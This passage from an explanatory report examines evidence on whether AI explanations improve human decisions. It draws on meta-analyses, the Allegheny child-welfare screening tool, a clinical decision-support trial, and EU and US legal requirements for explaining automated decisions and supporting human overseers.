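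The agreement between 0.07 and 0.09 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two meta-analyses share some experiments and Haag took some of the figures for those experiments from Schemmer and colleagues. The meta-analyses also distinguished explanations from plain advice differently, since Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation.

Reviews that count favourable studies can give a much more positive picture. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, published in May 2026, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions reported better diagnoses, and only four found no significant change. Such a count ignores the size of each effect and can include studies that didn't compare AI advice with and without an explanation. The favourable results include the neurosurgeons' improvement, although nearly all of it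 appeared before they saw a heatmap.

### People, systems and the better of the two

A person with explained advice can do better than a person without it and still do worse than the system alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with a system did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the system alone, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39), so they fell short of complementary performance.

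The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the system was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
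| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. A bank would therefore need to know how well its officers and its model each do alone before it could predict how well they would do together.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on such features and more on how to divide work between people and systems. But their analysis compared results with and without explanations across all the experiments, which used different tasks and systems. Haag's comparison of explained advice with advice alone is better suited to isolating what an explanation adds.

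A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. As of October 2026, AI agents had searched the literature for it, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone.

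This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable pooled finding on explanations, but it does not show that they caused the gains. People also gained more when the AI outperformed them, which happened mainly in decision tasks. If researchers provide explanations more often in such tasks, explanations would appear helpful even if they added nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for making many of them.

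Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A second AI agent found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers, but that sample was small and the human checks were no larger, so errors in the selection or coding of studies could remain.

### Opposite results behind one average

An average near zero can mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. At those two extremes, the person with explanations would score higher in 34% and 70% of the random pairs described above. A bank could not tell from the average of 0.07 whether explanations would help or harm its own decisions.

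Results seem to vary less in Haag's larger collection. About half of the variation among its 68 comparisons was more than chance would produce, but removing the five most unusual comparisons cut this share to 15% and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. Removing extremes always makes the remaining results look more alike, so those five may be cases where explanations really did much good or harm. Still, most of the remaining results are consistent with one small effect.

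Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found a possible reason why experiments had opposite results. They checked whether participants in the experiments from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis were told the right answer after each case. This feedback could teach people when the system tends to be wrong and what its explanations look like when it is.

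| Experiments with explanations | Number of results | Compared with the better of person and system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The average of these two figures, weighted by the number of results, is −0.22, almost the same as the −0.23 for all the experiments. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that explanations make no difference, even if they helped people who received feedback and harmed those who did not.

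It is uncertain whether they do, because the positive figure could be due to chance. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random either, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. Officers who use a system for years have far more time to learn, but their feedback can be slow because a loan can take years to go bad. The bank could give them quicker feedback by having them practise on old loans with known outcomes.

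### What the averages leave out

Haag excluded many articles to make the results comparable. Of those that reached the final stage of selection, 82 had no suitable control group, and 47 tested the same people with several kinds of support. What people learn under one condition can affect how they do in the next. But comparing people with themselves makes small effects easier to detect, and researchers often do it when experts are hard to recruit. The rule against testing the same people repeatedly would exclude both fraud experiments and the brain-scan trial, so the pooled figures may be less informative about professionals than about lay people.

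Another 37 articles had no objective yes-or-no measure of decisions. Tasks that ask for a number, such as the price of an apartment, therefore contribute little or nothing to the estimate of 0.09. The effect could differ for these tasks, because a person can move part of the way towards the system's figure instead of accepting or rejecting it.

Accuracy also does not show the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance. In the earlier example of a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases, an explanation could make officers slightly more willing to follow right advice and much more willing to follow wrong advice, yet leave their accuracy unchanged.

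| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70% | 50% | 24 cases | 10 cases | 66 |
| Advice with explanation | 75% | 70% | 20 cases | 14 cases | 66 |

A meta-analysis of accuracy would record no effect, even though officers now accept four more wrong recommendations and four more right ones. If most of the system's mistakes are approvals of people who will default, this change could lose the bank a lot of money. The preprint of the 2024 analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, recommends measures that account for the cost of each kind of error. Pooling the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations separately would also reveal the change, but experimenters would first have to report both rates consistently.

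## Observation of systems in use, and what the law requires

In an experiment, researchers show people an explanation and ask them to decide. At work, a loan officer can ignore the explanation, stop looking at it after a month, or follow a score she doubts because her manager counts how often she overrides it. Observing live services is the best way to find out how often this happens. But researchers can rarely isolate the explanation's own effect this way, because an organisation that adds one usually changes the software, the training and the rules at the same time.

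*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* tracked the use of a scheduling system among 156 hospital nurses in the second half of 2023. By the third month, 148 of them were using the system, but only 82 regularly looked at its SHAP explanations. The nurses' average rating for transparency rose from 2.6 to 4.3, and those who looked at the explanations more often were more satisfied overall. But there was no comparison group, and the rating may have risen because the nurses liked the new schedules better. Satisfied nurses may also have been more willing to read the explanations.

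### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania is one of the most closely studied systems in use. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff used to screen out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screen in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Since August 2016, a model has combined hundreds of items from county records into a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater chance that a child will later have to leave home.

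According to a paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), staff see the numerical score for most reports. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, a "high-risk protocol" message replaces the score and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, a "low-risk protocol" message appears and the default is no investigation. Supervisors can, and regularly do, override either default.

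The county's undated web page still describes the tool as in use. It also states that reports at the highest scores "must be investigated", which conflicts with the override rules in the 2024 paper. Neither the score nor the messages come with reasons, so research on the tool mostly shows how trained staff handle unexplained scores.

### When the displayed score was wrong

After the launch, a software fault fed wrong values into the tool, often a zero for families with a history in the records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. It compared the score that staff saw with the score that correct data would have produced. At the time, the highest scores carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report.

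| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Reports with a mandatory flag only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |

Staff were less likely to follow a wrong flag, but they still screened in most of the wrongly flagged reports. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

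"Wrong" here means that the model received bad data, so the experiment that the fault created provides little evidence about cases in which the data are right but the prediction is still poor. Staff could also look up the correct records themselves, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The staff may also have noticed fewer errors than the figures suggest. Among reports that deserved a mandatory flag, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw. That would happen if they caught the errors, but also if they paid little attention to the score. The share rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% afterwards, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this rise to the tool. But if the displayed score made no difference within this group, part of the rise may have another cause, such as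 staff reading the records more carefully.

An explanation that listed "past referrals: 0" would have alerted anyone who knew that the family had several. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff might have trusted such a summary and stopped checking the original records.

### Guessing at the reasons

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Most knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

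The staff worked out their own explanations for the scores. They guessed scores before running the tool, discussed surprising ones with colleagues, and ran the same report with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Much of what they concluded was right, including that earlier reports about a family raise the score. But some thought that a larger family always meant a higher score, when having more children lowers it. One screener said that the current allegations had no effect, then saw the score rise after new allegations were entered.

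Staff also had information that the model lacked. They recognised when separated parents were reporting each other out of spite, which raises the score because each report counts. In one case the tool had included the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. A list of reasons could have shown them sooner that the father's record affected the score, though no explanation method could have supplied what they knew about him. One screener asked for "the top three things influencing the score", and several thought that knowing more would help them judge when to trust it.

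Some staff followed scores they disagreed with. They had heard about monthly meetings where analysts reviewed how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol, and they felt pressure not to override it too often. They also had to justify each override in writing, which they found tedious. An experimenter who saw only the decisions would record over-reliance and might try to reduce it with a better chart, but a chart would not have removed the pressure or the paperwork.

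These interviews cover 13 people in one office, so they can show that such pressure exists but not how many decisions it changes. More recent evidence from child welfare suggests that many scores do not change decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. They seldom changed their decision when a score conflicted with their view, arguing that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for context.

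An attribution list could make this more common. If the list ranked past referrals first, caseworkers would have evidence for their complaint, whether or not those referrals were a good reason for concern in that case.

A score can still improve decisions overall. In a randomised field experiment on a child-protection tool, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) traced better outcomes for children to changes in screening decisions, not to changes in investigators' behaviour. But the experiment compared decisions with and without the tool, so it does not show what an explanation would add.

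In its 2024 paper, Allegheny County accepts that screeners lacked knowledge of the tool. The county planned a training module for new staff, feedback on individual overrides, and a clearer presentation of risk, possibly with separate scores for different outcomes. The plans did not include a list of reasons for each score.

### Designing reasons with social workers

Screeners in a Colorado county helped design such a list. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 of them for a year, using a model with 461 features. One team had said they wished they "knew how we got to the score".

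The designers changed several things that would have confused the screeners. In machine learning, a "positive" contribution raises the score, but for a screener a higher risk score is bad, so the display used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". The first version listed every feature, including many with almost no weight, and the revised version showed the top ten. The model stored a child's age both as a number and as yes-or-no age groups, so one could appear important while the other did not. The designers combined them into one line.

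Thirteen screeners then tried the tool on seven case descriptions. They called the list of SHAP contributions helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, and the page where they could change facts and see the new score helpful in 16.4%. Nobody chose the chart of which features mattered overall. The screeners worried that colleagues would read the fact-changing page as advice about what a family should change, but thought it could be useful for reviewing past decisions.

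These ratings show what screeners liked. Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the list improved decisions or test a version with only the score. To protect families, they paired real descriptions with artificially generated data, so the listed factors might not fit the description. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score matched their own judgment. If that holds in real work, officers and screeners may trust the list least when they are wrong and most need to reconsider.

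### Who reads explanations in organisations

Interviews by Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers were the main readers of explanations. When the readers were loan officers, insurance analysts or content moderators, organisations judged the explanations by whether the attributions added up to the model's score. Exact Shapley values always meet that criterion, whether or not the reader understands them. Some interviewees said that explainability had become a box to tick.

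Organisations did not show explanations to the people affected for several reasons. Some explanations took too long to calculate, and some could leak information about the model or its data. Many conflicted with what the organisation's own experts believed, so staff checked them first. This check can reveal a faulty model, but it can also lead staff to reject a true explanation because it looks wrong.

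The interviews date from 2019, so they cannot show who reads explanations today. In the earlier examples of nurses' schedules and fraud analysts' screens, explanations reach people who are not engineers, but these examples are too few to show that the overall pattern has changed.

In hospitals, developers and users still seem to want different things. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their normal work. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures, but knowing a model's score on a standard test is not enough for a doctor to decide whether to order a scan.

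Like the Allegheny screeners, the clinicians experimented with systems to learn how they behaved. They largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, and what people say they need may differ from what they use. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, acute-care staff also asked for transparent algorithms, but they were responding to mock alerts.

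### Emergency doctors who stopped opening the tool

Evidence from live use in emergency departments is scarce. The review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only 8 of 20 studies had tested a tool in live or prospective use.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a newer trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of Shaked, a system that uses several language models. For four weeks, one emergency unit had the system and a parallel unit did not. The two units saw 1,138 patients in total. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% of opportunities to 30% over the four weeks.

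The odds that a doctor would open the system also fell by 28% with each additional hour on duty. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 17% chance after six. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, where they may have expected more help.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but hours on duty also correlate with the time of day, the number of patients waiting and the kinds of patients who arrive. Fatigue within a shift does not explain the decline over four weeks either. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have learned which cases did not need it.

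The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported in July that, according to the developers, the system shortened admission by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes. The trial measured a 9.4-minute reduction in the time for consultations, which could be due to chance. The two sets of figures may cover different periods and departments, but the trial had a comparison unit.

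Use can also rise over time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where staff used an AI tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Use rose over the three months in nearly all the clinics, though in September it still varied between them, from about 41% to 81%. The clinics differed from the emergency unit in too many ways to identify what caused the different trends.

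Neither study compared the tool with and without an explanation, but both show that an explanation inside a tool can help only if someone opens it. In most experiments the explanation is already on the screen, so those experiments cannot show whether people would open it.

### What the law owes the person affected

Some legal duties require giving reasons to the applicant or patient, and others are meant to help the person who oversees the system. An explanation that meets one kind of duty may not help meet the other.

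The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This can apply even when a loan officer has the last word. How often officers override the score therefore matters for the applicant's legal rights as well as for the quality of the decisions.

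In February 2025, the Court explained what the information must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the secret against the person's right to the information.

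Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision seriously affects someone. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but systems that detect financial fraud do not.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The rule's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

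For a scorecard, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The choice can change the answer. Suppose the loan officer's system were a scorecard with these points:

| | Credit already in use | Recent application |
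|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 5 | 2 |
| Average of all applicants | 16 | 6 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 9 | 8 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 11 | 4 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 4 | 6 |

The main reason is credit use under the first method and the recent application under the second. Both are acceptable, but they would direct the applicant's attention to different things. The difference again comes from the choice of background data, which here has legal consequences.

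### What the law asks for the human overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the person supervising it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

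Under the Act as passed in 2024, Articles 14, 26 and 86 were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, and the same proposal covered the rules for that classification. A bank should therefore check the published text of the amendment to see which of these duties already apply.

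### Whether an attribution list is enough

The loan officer's chart comes closest to meeting the American duty. The bank could give as its reasons the two factors that lowered the score, credit already in use and the recent application, if they were the principal ones. In computer tests, attributions often got the size of an effect wrong, so the bank would have to check the chart's attributions against the model.

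The chart does less to satisfy the Court's ruling. The applicant has 43 points and needs 50, but he cannot tell from the −11 for credit use whether using less credit would raise his score enough. The bank would have to run the model on his file with lower credit use to find out. A sentence such as "with half as much credit in use, your score would have been 51" is closer to what the Court described and easier to understand. It would still describe his score and not his chances of repaying.

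Article 86 entitles the applicant to know what part the score played in the decision, which no attribution method can show. If the officer barely looked at the score of 43 and refused him because of a doubtful payslip, the chart would faithfully explain the score but not the refusal. Only the officer or the bank's records can show how the score was used.

For the purposes of Article 14, a chart might help the officer interpret the output. But it does not show how accurate the model is, which applicants the model handles badly, or when to doubt it. The experiments with professionals also give little reason to expect her to catch more errors with the chart. Error rates for similar applicants, a warning about unusual files, and practice on past cases that include wrong scores may help her more.

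She also needs to be free to act on her doubts. Allegheny's supervisors had the authority to override a high-risk score, but some staff felt overriding scores too often would count against them. A bank can look for the same problem by recording how overrides vary with workload and between managers, and by asking officers in confidence when they last followed a score they believed was wrong.
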